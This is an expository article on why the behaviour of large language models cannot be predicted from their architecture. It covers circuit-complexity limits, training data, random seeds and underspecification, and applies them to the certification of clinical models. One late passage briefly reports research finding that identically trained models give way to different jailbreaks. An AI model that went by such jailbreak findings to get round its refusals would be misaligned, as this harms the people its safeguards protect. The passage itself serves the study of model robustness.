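# Why the behaviour of billion-parameter language models cannot be predicted from their architecture, and what this means for certifying clinical models

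## What an architecture specifies and what training adds

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The predictions come from a neural network, a mathematical function that combines many simple units and, in the larger models, contains billions of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure called training, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers using a large body of text. Hospitals are interested in such programs largely because medicine depends on written records. *Integrating natural language processing into radiation oncology* (Khanmohammadi, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2025), a guide for clinicians, lists uses that researchers have tried, including summarising patient records, extracting disease stages from clinical notes and supporting treatment decisions. Before a model is used in patient care, somebody has to assess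 its behaviour, meaning the outputs it will give, including errors, across the questions it may receive.

Suppose a hospital assessor is given this task and the supplier has disclosed the model's full architecture, which specifies the kinds of layer, their number and size, and how they connect. From this the assessor can work out how much computation goes into each answer and how long a text the model can take in. The architecture also implies some formal limits on what any network of that shape can compute. But the assessor cannot tell from it whether the model will recommend the right dose for a particular patient, because that depends on numbers set in training, which the architecture does not specify.

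### How a language model produces an answer

A neural network operates on numbers, so software called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and the software to run them, gives an example in *LLaMA*, its documentation page for a family of models that Meta released in 2023. The sentence "Hello this is a test" becomes 15043, 445, 338, 263 and 1243, after an initial 1 that marks the beginning of the text. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the family, reports that the tokenizer splits every number into single digits, so the 250 in a dose of 250 mg enters the network as a 2, a 5 and a 0.

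The network looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In the smallest LLaMA model, each list has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part compares each position in the text with every earlier one, turns the comparisons into proportions that add up to one, and mixes information from the earlier positions in those proportions. The feed-forward part then transforms the result at each position separately.

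In a clinical note that says "patient denies chest pain", the architecture guarantees that information from "denies" can reach the position of "pain". Training sets the parameters that determine how much attention "denies" receives and how later layers use that information. Khanmohammadi and colleagues remark that software for extracting treatment side effects from clinical notes performs worse when the note negates a symptom.

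After the last layer, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again until the answer is complete. This step of picking a token is called sampling, and it usually involves chance. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) gives Meta's default settings for Llama 2 7B as a temperature of 0.6 and a "top p" of 0.9. A temperature below 1 makes the most probable tokens even more probable, and a top p of 0.9 keeps only the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

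In an invented example, a model is writing a dosing instruction in which the correct next word is "weekly". It gives "weekly" a probability of 0.6, "daily" 0.3 and "monthly" 0.1. The temperature setting changes these to about 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. The top p setting then removes "monthly", which leaves "weekly" at about 0.76 and "daily" at 0.24. The same model, given the same question, would therefore write the wrong instruction about one time in four. A hospital can remove this randomness by having the software always take the most probable token, but this does not correct the probabilities. If training had made "daily" the most probable word, the answer would be wrong every time.

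Training produces those probabilities, starting from random numbers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts each next token in a text, and an algorithm called gradient descent then changes the numbers slightly to make the true next token more probable. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, and training reduces it step by step. According to Microsoft Azure's model description, *Llama 2 7b*, pretraining covered 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2, and the version with 7 billion parameters took 184,320 hours of processor time, or 21 years on a single processor. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. It changes the numbers but not the architecture.

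### One neuron with two behaviours

Even a single artificial neuron, the simplest unit of a network, shows the split between plan and numbers. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) defines a neuron as a function that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through another function that acts as a threshold.

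Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and both weights are 1. The neuron outputs 1 if the sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The first input represents fever, the second represents a stiff neck, and an output of 1 is an alarm that the patient may have meningitis.

| Fever | Stiff neck | Sum | Output with threshold 1.5 | Output with threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
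| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the neuron computes AND, so it raises the alarm only when both signs are present. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes it compute OR, so one sign is enough. For a patient with a fever and a supple neck, only the OR version raises the alarm. Both versions have the same architecture (two inputs, one sum, one threshold), so an assessor could not tell from a drawing of it which output to expect.

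Training determines whether the neuron computes AND or OR. Suppose that its threshold starts at 1.5, and that the training procedure lowers the threshold by 1 whenever the neuron misses a case of meningitis. The neuron will switch from AND to OR after the first patient in the data who had the disease but only one of the signs. If the data contain no such patient, it will keep computing AND. Its behaviour depends on the records that somebody happened to collect, so an assessor must ask about more than the design.

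In Stein and Raidl's mathematical description, an architecture defines a set of networks with the same structure, and a particular choice of weights picks out one of them. If training can change the little neuron's two weights as well as its threshold, the neuron can compute 14 of the 16 possible rules on two yes-or-no inputs. It can never compute "exactly one of the two signs" or the opposite of that rule, but an assessor can't tell from the architecture which of the other 14 it will compute. In a full network, the choice also depends on the random starting weights and the training data, in ways that Stein and Raidl compare to the sensitivity of complex physical systems.

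### Counting the parameters of a published model

The numbers a model learns in training, including thresholds and similar constants, are usually called parameters, and often weights. Anyone can count them in a model whose architecture is published, such as Llama 2 7B, which is old and small by 2026 standards but makes the arithmetic easy to check. It has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 (the length of the list of numbers at each position), a feed-forward width of 11,008 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

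Most of the parameters are in tables of numbers. Each attention part uses four tables of 4,096 by 4,096. Three prepare the comparison and the material to be mixed, and the fourth processes the mixture. Each feed-forward part uses three tables of 4,096 by 11,008. One more table turns tokens into lists of numbers at the start, and another turns the final list into scores.

| Part of the model | Calculation | Parameters |
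|---|---|---|
| Input table | 32,000 × 4,096 | 131,072,000 |
| Attention | 32 × 4 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 2,147,483,648 |
| Feed-forward | 32 × 3 × 4,096 × 11,008 | 4,328,521,728 |
| Factors that keep values in range | 65 × 4,096 | 266,240 |
| Output table | 32,000 × 4,096 | 131,072,000 |
| Total | | 6,738,415,616 |

That is about 6.7 billion parameters, the figure Touvron and colleagues give for the first LLaMA model of this size. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 13.5 gigabytes, which matches the two weight files of 9.98 and 3.5 gigabytes in Hugging Face's *Llama-2-7b-hf*. The configuration file in the same folder specifies the architecture in 609 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph. The weights take up about 22 million times as much space.

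The comparison slightly understates what is needed to specify the architecture, because the small file holds the sizes and the name of a model type, and the program code for that type is also needed. But that code is short too. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that can learn to recognise objects in pictures, whereas the trained network consists of millions of weights.

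They also explain why the gap should be so large. Most of the information in a working network comes from the world, which is full of particulars that follow from no general rule. Their example is an adult's knowledge that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, which nobody could deduce from the anatomy of the brain. Similarly, nobody could deduce which drugs interact dangerously, and at what dose, from a layer count of 32 and a width of 4,096. If the model gets such facts right, it learned them in training.

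The assessor could build and run the model using only the disclosed architecture. According to the Hugging Face documentation, creating a model from its configuration does not load the trained weights. The software instead fills the tables with small random numbers, so the model has the right architecture in every detail but produces gibberish.

Published models with the same architecture can also behave differently because of their training. The base version of Llama 2 7B continues whatever text it receives, while Meta fine-tuned the chat version to hold a conversation. A user of Nvidia's developer forum posted the base version's configuration file in *Transform Llama config to Gemv scale*, and a copy of the chat version's is on Hugging Face in *Llama-2-7b-chat-hf / config.json*. The files match in every entry that describes the architecture and differ only in a file path and the software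 version number. An assessor given both files could not tell from them which model would answer a question and which might continue it with more questions.

### Architecture, weights and understanding

A developer can disclose the weights as well as the architecture. The architecture gives an assessor the model's plan, and the weights add the 13.5 gigabytes of numbers. An assessor who understands what the weights compute can also explain, in terms a person can follow, how the model gets from a question to its answer.

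Olah's informal 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares neural networks to ordinary software. The architecture is like the machine that runs a program, and the parameters are like the compiled program, binary code that a processor can run but a person can hardly read. By this analogy, an assessor who has only the architecture knows what kind of computer will run the program but has not seen the program.

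Language models differ from the medical software that assessors are used to, which begins as source code that people write and others can inspect. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out that training goes directly from an objective to the finished parameters, with nothing like source code in between. A supplier who fails to produce readable code for a model's medical judgements may therefore not be hiding anything.

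A hospital that has the weights can still run the model on any question, as often as it likes, and check that the version on the wards is the one that was tested. In a narrow sense this makes the model's answers predictable, because the hospital can always compute the next one. But it can only compute them one at a time, and the number of possible questions is practically unlimited. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10 to the power of 450 different texts of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but Olah argues that the inputs that make sense still vary in far too many ways for anyone to go through them.

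Knowing the weights does not by itself explain a network's behaviour either. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes a bank customer, Lucie, whose creditworthiness a neural network has scored. The bank offers her a complete diagram of the network, with ten levels of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, each labelled with its weight. She would then have both the architecture and the weights, but would be no nearer to knowing why she got her score. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) describe researchers as being in the same position with their own networks. They can inspect every weight and every intermediate value, but beyond pointing at these they cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording left open whether a compact, readable description might one day be found. Olah is more hopeful, because programmers can understand very large compiled programs with enough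 work.

The hospital in this example has an unusually open supplier. Many commercial suppliers disclose neither the architecture nor the weights. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, Khanmohammadi and colleagues give only an estimate of "hundreds of billions" of parameters. Somewhat earlier models were less secret. Touvron and colleagues class GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM as not publicly available, but state the size of each. A hospital that uses a closed model typically sends text to the supplier's servers and gets text back, and it knows only what it observes in this exchange and what the supplier tells it.

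### Average scores and particular answers

"Predicting the behaviour of a model" can mean predicting an average, such as the share of questions the model will get right on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule), or predicting its answer to a particular question about a particular patient. Much disagreement on the subject comes from confusing the two.

Averages are what the whole procedure deals in. Training, as Stein and Raidl describe it, searches for the network whose predictions deviate least from the correct ones on average over the training examples, and developers then accept the network if it performs well on a separate set of test examples. Forecasts of a model's ability have the same character. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected design features of 92 openly available models, including their architecture and the make-up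 of their training data, and used these to predict scores on 12 benchmarks. For most of the benchmarks the score was accuracy, which they define as

accuracy = (1/n) × (number of questions on which the model's answer matches the correct one),

where n is the number of questions in the test. The formula adds up hits and discards the information about where they fell. Two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly have the same accuracy of 0.8. If their errors fall on different questions, then on 40 of the 100 one model is right and the other wrong. A method that forecast 0.8 for both would be a complete success as a forecast of accuracy, and it would be silent on all 40.

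In a clinic, a model's errors may also be concentrated in one group of patients. Suppose a model correctly answers 950 of 1,000 test questions about doses, and 60 of the questions concern patients with kidney failure. If all 50 errors fall among those 60 questions, the model is wrong on five out of six questions about these patients, even though a forecast of 95 per cent accuracy would have been correct.

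## What the architecture alone does predict

An assessor can work out some facts about a language model before it is trained, because they hold for every possible setting of its weights. Llama 2 7B takes in at most 4,096 tokens at a time. If a patient's record is longer, the software has to leave part of it out, and training cannot make the answer depend on a penicillin allergy recorded in that part. The assessor can also calculate the computation per token. Nearly every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition for each token, which makes about 13 billion operations, and attention adds comparisons that increase in number with the length of the text.

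The architecture also fixes how many consecutive steps the model takes to produce each token. Within a layer, the computer can work on all positions of the text at once, but it can't start a layer until it has finished the one below. A 32-layer model therefore does 32 layers of consecutive work between reading a question and producing the first token, however hard the question is, whereas a doctor can take longer over a difficult case before saying anything. The best argument that architecture predicts behaviour rests on this limit, because mathematicians know a good deal about what computations with so few consecutive steps can't do.

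### What a fixed number of layers can compute

According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), essentially all large language models in use today rely on transformers, the family of architectures built from attention and feed-forward layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) provides the central theorem about the limits of transformers, which it compares with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates that each turn some yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output, which is also the number of steps it needs when gates work in parallel wherever possible.

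The theorem places the problems transformers can solve in a class called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of fixed depth can solve it however long the input is, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The gates are threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. The meningitis neuron in the previous section is a threshold gate. Adding up a long list of numbers is in TC0 because it splits into many small pieces that circuits can do in parallel.

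The proof assumes that the numbers inside the model have limited precision. For a text of *n* tokens, each value may have only about log *n* bits, which is enough to record a position in the text but far too few to hold the whole text. A value that short has few possible settings, so a circuit can replace any function of it with a look-up table of depth 3. Each layer needs three such tables and two sums over all positions. If a sum has depth *s*, a model with *L* layers becomes a circuit with

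depth = 3 + *L*(9 + 2*s*).

For 32 layers this is 291 + 64*s*, regardless of the length of the text. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) later sharpened the result by showing that anything such a transformer computes can be written as a formula of elementary logic extended with a symbol for "most".

The limit depends on the precision assumed. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation relied on infinitely precise numbers, which no computer has. If the number of bits stays constant as texts get longer, transformers fall into a smaller class, AC0, whose circuits can't decide whether most of their inputs are 1. Real models use a constant 16 or 32 bits, which is stricter than Merrill and Sabharwal assumed, so their limit covers real models too.

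To show that a transformer that answers at once cannot solve a problem, one must also show that the problem lies outside TC0. Nobody has proved this for any problem with a reasonably fast algorithm. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than a class called NC1, whose circuits may get deeper, but only slowly, as the input grows. If they are right, no such transformer can solve the hardest problems in NC1 at every input length.

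### Following swaps among five patients

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) describes one of those problems using five balls that repeatedly change places. The task is to work out where ball 5 ends up. On a ward, it could be finding the final beds of five patients, A to E, who start in beds 1 to 5, from a log of who changed places with whom.

| Log entry | Bed 1 | Bed 2 | Bed 3 | Bed 4 | Bed 5 |
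|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| Beds 1 and 3 swap | C | B | A | D | E |
| Beds 3 and 5 swap | C | B | E | D | A |
| Beds 2 and 4 swap | C | D | E | B | A |
| Beds 1 and 2 swap | D | C | E | B | A |

A nurse would go down the log line by line, taking one step per swap. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it would soon run out of steps if it worked this way.

The model can do better by combining swaps in pairs. The first two entries together move the patient in bed 1 to bed 5, the one in bed 5 to bed 3 and the one in bed 3 to bed 1. The last two move the patient in bed 1 to bed 2, the one in bed 2 to bed 4 and the one in bed 4 to bed 1. The model can work out both combinations at the same time and combine the results. Patient A goes from bed 1 to bed 5 and stays there, as in the table. Each round halves the number of rearrangements that remain, so 1,000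 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. But a longer log still needs more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

Some simpler problems can be solved in a fixed number of rounds. To find out whether a light is on after many flicks of its switch, you only need to count the flicks, and counting is in TC0. With beds, the order of the swaps matters too. If the first two swaps in the table trade places, patient A ends up in bed 3 instead of bed 5. Even so, rearrangements of up to four objects break down into counting problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Five is the smallest number for which this breakdown fails. As Merrill and colleagues explain, David Barrington proved in the 1980s that following rearrangements of five objects is as hard as anything in NC1. A method that tracked the beds in a fixed number of rounds for logs of every length would therefore make TC0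 and NC1 the same class.

At limited lengths, the number of layers says how far suitable weights could certainly reach. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show that a slightly idealised transformer can follow *n* rearrangements, each written as one token, if it has

4 × log₂ *n* + 5 layers,

with the logarithm rounded up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 rearrangements and 80 layers for 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.)

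They also trained models on the task and recorded the longest sequence on which the best of several training runs was still at least 95 per cent accurate. As the theory predicted, this length grew exponentially with the number of layers. Their fitted curve gives about 23 rearrangements for 6 layers and about 310 for 24. Doubling the width of a 6-layer model from 512 to 1,024 raises the length only from about 23 to 30. This is a success for prediction from architecture, although the models had learned only this task and the curve's constants had to be estimated from the experiment.

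### How a chain of thought adds steps

The limit applies to a model that answers immediately. If the model first writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, each new token starts another pass through all the layers, and that pass can use everything written so far. For the log above, the model could write CBADE, CBEDA, CDEBA and DCEBA and then read off the answer. Each arrangement is one swap away from the previous one, so the layers never have to do more than one swap at a time.

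How much this helps depends on how many intermediate tokens the model writes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton if it writes a number of tokens proportional to the length of its input. A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed set of states. Five patients can occupy five beds in 120 ways, so the ward is an automaton with 120 states. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. These proofs idealise the attention and slightly change how the model rescales its values. A very short chain adds little, because a model that writes only about log *n* tokens for an input of length *n* stays within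 TC0.

Experiments support this. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that writing out intermediate steps made models much more accurate at finding the combined result of several rearrangements, especially models with few layers.

For an assessor, this weakens the argument from architecture. Most current models write intermediate steps, and how many they write depends on their training and instructions. The number of layers still fixes the work behind each token, but it no longer limits the work behind the answer. What remains is a looser limit from the context length, because the log and the chain of thought have to fit into it together. (Whether the written steps reflect the computation that produces the answer is a separate question.)

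### State-space models

Some language models replace attention with a running summary. A state-space model such as Mamba keeps a list of numbers, its state, and updates the state at each token:

new state = *A* × old state + *B* × current token,

where *A* and *B* are tables of numbers. It looks like the nurse going down the log, so one might expect it to follow swaps of any length.

Merrill and colleagues proved otherwise for Mamba and an older relative, S4, in a 2024 paper. In S4 the table *A* is the same at every token. In Mamba it can change, but it only rescales each number in the state separately, and rescaling gives the same result in any order. In both cases a circuit can compute the combined effect of all the updates in a fixed number of steps. Both models are therefore in TC0, like transformers, and can't follow five objects at unlimited length if the usual conjecture holds. The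 paper also describes a small change that removes the limit, which is to let the current token set every entry of *A*. The update can then exchange numbers within the state, and a single layer is enough for a log of any length.

Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* that the newer designs DeltaNet and RWKV-7, whose updates mix the numbers in the state, can solve problems that are probably beyond transformers and Mamba, while running almost as efficiently on parallel hardware. You can't always tell from a design's name which limit applies. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) cites earlier work in which Mamba could learn the light-switch problem once its rescaling factors were allowed to be negative, and presents a version of Mamba-3 built for problems in which order matters.

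The running summary has a fixed size, so it can't hold every detail of a long text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives this as a reason for combining layers that keep such a summary with attention, which can look up earlier passages directly. According to *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026), a hybrid can follow a changing pointer and then retrieve the item it points to, which neither kind of layer can fully do alone under the standard assumptions. On a ward, this would mean working out who is now in bed 5 and then finding that patient's allergies earlier in the notes. An assessor who knows which kinds of layer a model has therefore knows something relevant to such a task.

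### From an upper bound to a prediction

All these limits are upper bounds on what a model could do with the best possible weights. As with the meningitis neuron, the architecture permits many functions, and training determines which one the model computes.

The theorem about swaps implies that no single set of weights gives the right immediate answer for every log of every length. It doesn't establish at what length errors begin or how common they are, and a model that fails on one log in a million would be consistent with it. Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out in 2022 that their results hold only for sufficiently long inputs and that transformers might easily solve the same problems on short ones. Every real model has a maximum context length, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't rule out anything a hospital could observe.

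A model may also fail at problems the bound permits. In 2024, Merrill and colleagues tested transformers, S4 and Mamba on an order-dependent problem known to be in TC0, and all three still needed more layers as the sequences got longer. The results don't show whether these architectures are unable to express a solution of fixed depth or whether training failed to find one. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) concludes that transformers can learn a correct method for deciding whether two points in a network are connected, but only with the right data.

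Even when training succeeds, the architecture may not determine which method the model learns. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to follow sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. Some models learned to combine neighbouring rearrangements in rounds, as described above. Others first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then worked out which of the remaining arrangements was correct. Both methods appeared even when the training runs differed only in the order of the data.

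Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the length they had trained on, and then their accuracy fell steeply. Those that combined rearrangements in rounds generally stayed accurate at greater lengths. The others could still tell odd arrangements from even ones at lengths where they already got the arrangement itself wrong. An assessor who tested both kinds on short logs would see no difference between them, and could not predict from the architecture the difference that appears on longer logs.

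Suppose a supplier claims that its 32-layer transformer can read a bed log of any length and immediately name the patient in bed 5 without error. The assessor can reject this claim without running any tests, provided that TC0 and NC1 differ. The hospital could instead ask for a model that writes out the arrangement after each swap, or process the log with a few lines of ordinary software.

A doctor might ask the same model whether a patient with rheumatoid arthritis should stay on her weekly dose of methotrexate after her kidney function has fallen. The question fits into a hundred tokens and requires no long chain of dependent steps. Depending on its weights, a model with this architecture could produce either a warning that the drug can build up to toxic levels or advice to carry on as before.

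## What experiments show about architecture, data, random seed and fine-tuning

The architecture doesn't determine which of the two answers about methotrexate a model gives, so something in training must. To find out what, researchers change one ingredient of a model, either the architecture, the training data or the random seed, and keep the others the same. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

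Such experiments take a lot of computing time. Training Llama 2 7B with ten different seeds would take about 1.8 million hours of processor time, so most of the evidence comes from much smaller models or from comparing existing ones.

### Predicting the scores of 92 published models

Liu and colleagues compared 92 existing models from 2019 to 2024, with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they fitted one predictor that used only the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and another that could also use details of the architecture and data, such as how a model represents token order or how much code its training text contained. They tested both predictors on models left out of the fitting and measured the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual scores.

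| Benchmark | Error when guessing the median score | Error from size and tokens | Error from all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |

On MMLU, using size and token count reduces the error from 12.3 percentage points to 4.0, and adding the other features Liu and colleagues had for each model removes only another half a point. Across the benchmarks, these extra features reduce the error by between 3 per cent (on MathQA, another mathematics test) and 28 per cent (on Lambada).

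Most of the useful extra features described the training data. Models with more than about 20 to 25 per cent code in their training text did better at programming and worse on tests of ordinary language. Architectural choices unrelated to size had minor effects. After a correction for publication bias, three popular choices were each associated with an accuracy gain of only about 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points.

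These are observations of models that other people designed, and a developer who adopts a newer architecture may well choose better data too. Designs that did badly may never have been released. All 92 models are ordinary transformers, so the comparison leaves out other families, such as state-space models. In a small experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models of 460 million parameters on different mixtures of code, web pages and other text. The results mostly agreed with what the comparison had suggested about data, but Liu and colleagues ran no similar experiment on architecture.

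### Replacing Llama by Mamba

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of architecture directly. They trained Llama-type transformers and Mamba models from scratch, each with about 420 million parameters, on three collections of text. Adding models published by others gave them more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training.

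For each checkpoint they measured the loss on ordinary text and the loss on benchmark questions. As training goes on, both fall, and the points trace a curve that follows the formula

loss on questions ≈ *K* × (loss on text − *E*₁)^*κ* + *E*₂.

Here *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data could reach, and *K* and *κ* are constants fitted to the points. The curve describes how well progress in predicting text carries over to answering questions. If Mamba generalised differently from Llama, its checkpoints would lie on a different curve.

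Changing the training data moved the curve a long way, while replacing one architecture with the other moved it only slightly. Changes to model size, context length and the settings of the training algorithm made almost no difference. The losses after about 8 billion tokens show roughly how these effects compare in size.

| Training data | Architecture | Loss on text | Loss on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
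| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

When trained on the same data, the two architectures differ by at most 0.16 in their loss on questions. Training on either of the other two datasets instead of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, raises that loss by 0.64 to 0.87. More than half of this increase comes from MMLU, where the loss is a little over 2 after training on FineWeb-Edu and between 4.5 and 5.3 with the other two. The models trained on The Pile predict text best but do much worse on questions than those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

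Because the researchers changed one thing at a time, this is better evidence about causes than the comparison of published models, but it is evidence about loss. The loss on a question depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so it doesn't show which wrong answer the model would give instead. On ARC-Challenge, a test of difficult science questions, one Mamba model never did better than chance, yet the formula described its loss as well as it did on the other tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether models on the same curve also behave alike.

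### Tasks on which architecture does matter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and compared transformers with three designs that keep a running summary of the text, including Mamba2. The transformers were better at finding facts in a passage, even when it was shorter than the training texts. On artificial tasks, which give much less noisy results, the running-summary models stored about 40 per cent more facts for their size, but the transformers could follow chains of references two to four times as long.

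Allen-Zhu attributes the weakness to small errors in storing and retrieving facts, which add up when one fact leads to the next. He rejects the explanation that the summary is too small to hold the passage, because the summary in each layer has far more room than the artificial tasks require. He also warns against judging architectures by loss, since models like Mamba often reach a lower loss early in training by memorising and then do poorly on tasks that need several steps.

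These findings are compatible with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, whose benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense that a model must have learned in training. A short question about methotrexate also tests such knowledge, so the training data should matter more than the choice between Llama and Mamba. If a hospital wants a model to find an allergy in forty pages of notes, the assessor should also ask about the architecture.

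An architecture's name may be a poor guide to why a model performs well. Mamba2 contains a small component that mixes each token with its immediate neighbours. When Allen-Zhu removed it, Mamba2's performance fell to that of GLA, a simpler design. When he added a similar component to GLA, it caught up with Mamba2. He thinks training often settles on a simple function even when the architecture allows a complicated one.

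### Same architecture, same data, different seed

To test whether a full description of a model's architecture and data is enough to predict its behaviour, researchers can train the same model on the same data several times and change only the seed. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues did this for five sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The seed set both the starting weights and the order of the training text.

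Models of the same size generally reached similar accuracy, larger models did better on average than smaller ones, and the main phases of learning came at about the same point in every run. Two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, were exceptions. Their loss suddenly jumped during training, and their accuracy dropped and ended below that of the other eight runs at that size.

The individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would arise by chance:

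kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On two tests of science questions, kappa between models with different seeds was about 0.5 at the end of training. If each question has four options, two models guessing at random would agree a quarter of the time, and a kappa of 0.5 means that the models choose the same option for 62.5 per cent of the questions.

Some of this disagreement arises because the models are weak and must often be close to guessing. Two models that each get 95 per cent of the questions right can differ on at most 10 per cent of them. Better models should therefore agree more, but whenever two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, which matters in a clinic.

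Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked at the same Pythia models more closely. Instead of final answers they compared the probabilities that two models give to every possible next token, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all tokens of *p* × log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the probability from one model and *q* the probability from the other. If one model gives "weekly" 0.6, "daily" 0.3 and "monthly" 0.1, and the other swaps the first two, the divergence is 0.3 bits. It is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability.

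At the start of training, the models all give every token almost the same probability. Until about step 256 they converge, because they are all learning the same word frequencies. Then each begins to use the context in its own way, and they move apart until about step 2,000, even though their loss keeps falling. After that they slowly converge again. The larger models do so faster, and the smallest end training about as far apart as they began.

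The divergence also depends on the word. The predictions of models with different seeds converged on frequent words and grammatical ones such as "the" and "of". They converged less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they ended up further apart than before training. Fehlauer and colleagues used general English text and did not examine medical vocabulary separately, but drug and disease names are nouns, and most are rare.

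At 1.3 billion parameters, scores still vary noticeably with the random seed. When Allen-Zhu changed the seed, accuracy moved by up to 4 percentage points on Lambada and 3 on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. It moved by 8 and 9 points on two tests that require a model to find facts in a document. Scores also varied when he kept the order of the data fixed and changed only the starting weights. These differences are small compared with the gap between a model of 14 million parameters and one of 410 million, so they hardly show in a comparison of sizes, but they can exceed the 2-point gains that papers on new architectures often report. If a supplier's new version scores 3 points higher at finding facts in documents, the gain may come from a better model or only from a different seed.

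Which harmful requests a model refuses also depends on its pretraining run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared the refusals of 150 models. Refusal patterns correlated at 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, but at only 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data.

All these models are small, and the larger Pythia models converged faster, so the largest models in use today may differ less from seed to seed. Few people could test this. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one set of ten models that share the Llama 2 7B architecture and were trained with different seeds, but their developers have not released the checkpoints.

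### Underspecification

Two models can have the same score and still give different answers, as the meningitis neuron illustrates. Suppose that every patient in a hospital's records had either both fever and a stiff neck or neither, and that everyone with both signs had the disease and nobody else did. Any threshold between 0 and 2 then classifies every record correctly. If a training run starts with a random threshold in that range, there are no errors to correct, so training leaves the threshold unchanged.

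About half of the seeds will leave the threshold below 1, so the neuron computes OR. With the other seeds, it computes AND. The two versions differ only on patients with one sign but not the other, and the records contain no such patients. Both versions therefore score 100 per cent on the records, and would do so on a thousand more of the same kind.

A training procedure is underspecified if several different networks do equally well on its data and its test. D'Amour and colleagues argued in a 2022 paper that this problem affects machine learning in general. Chang and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that two training runs with different seeds can have nearly the same accuracy but differ in their individual predictions and measured biases.

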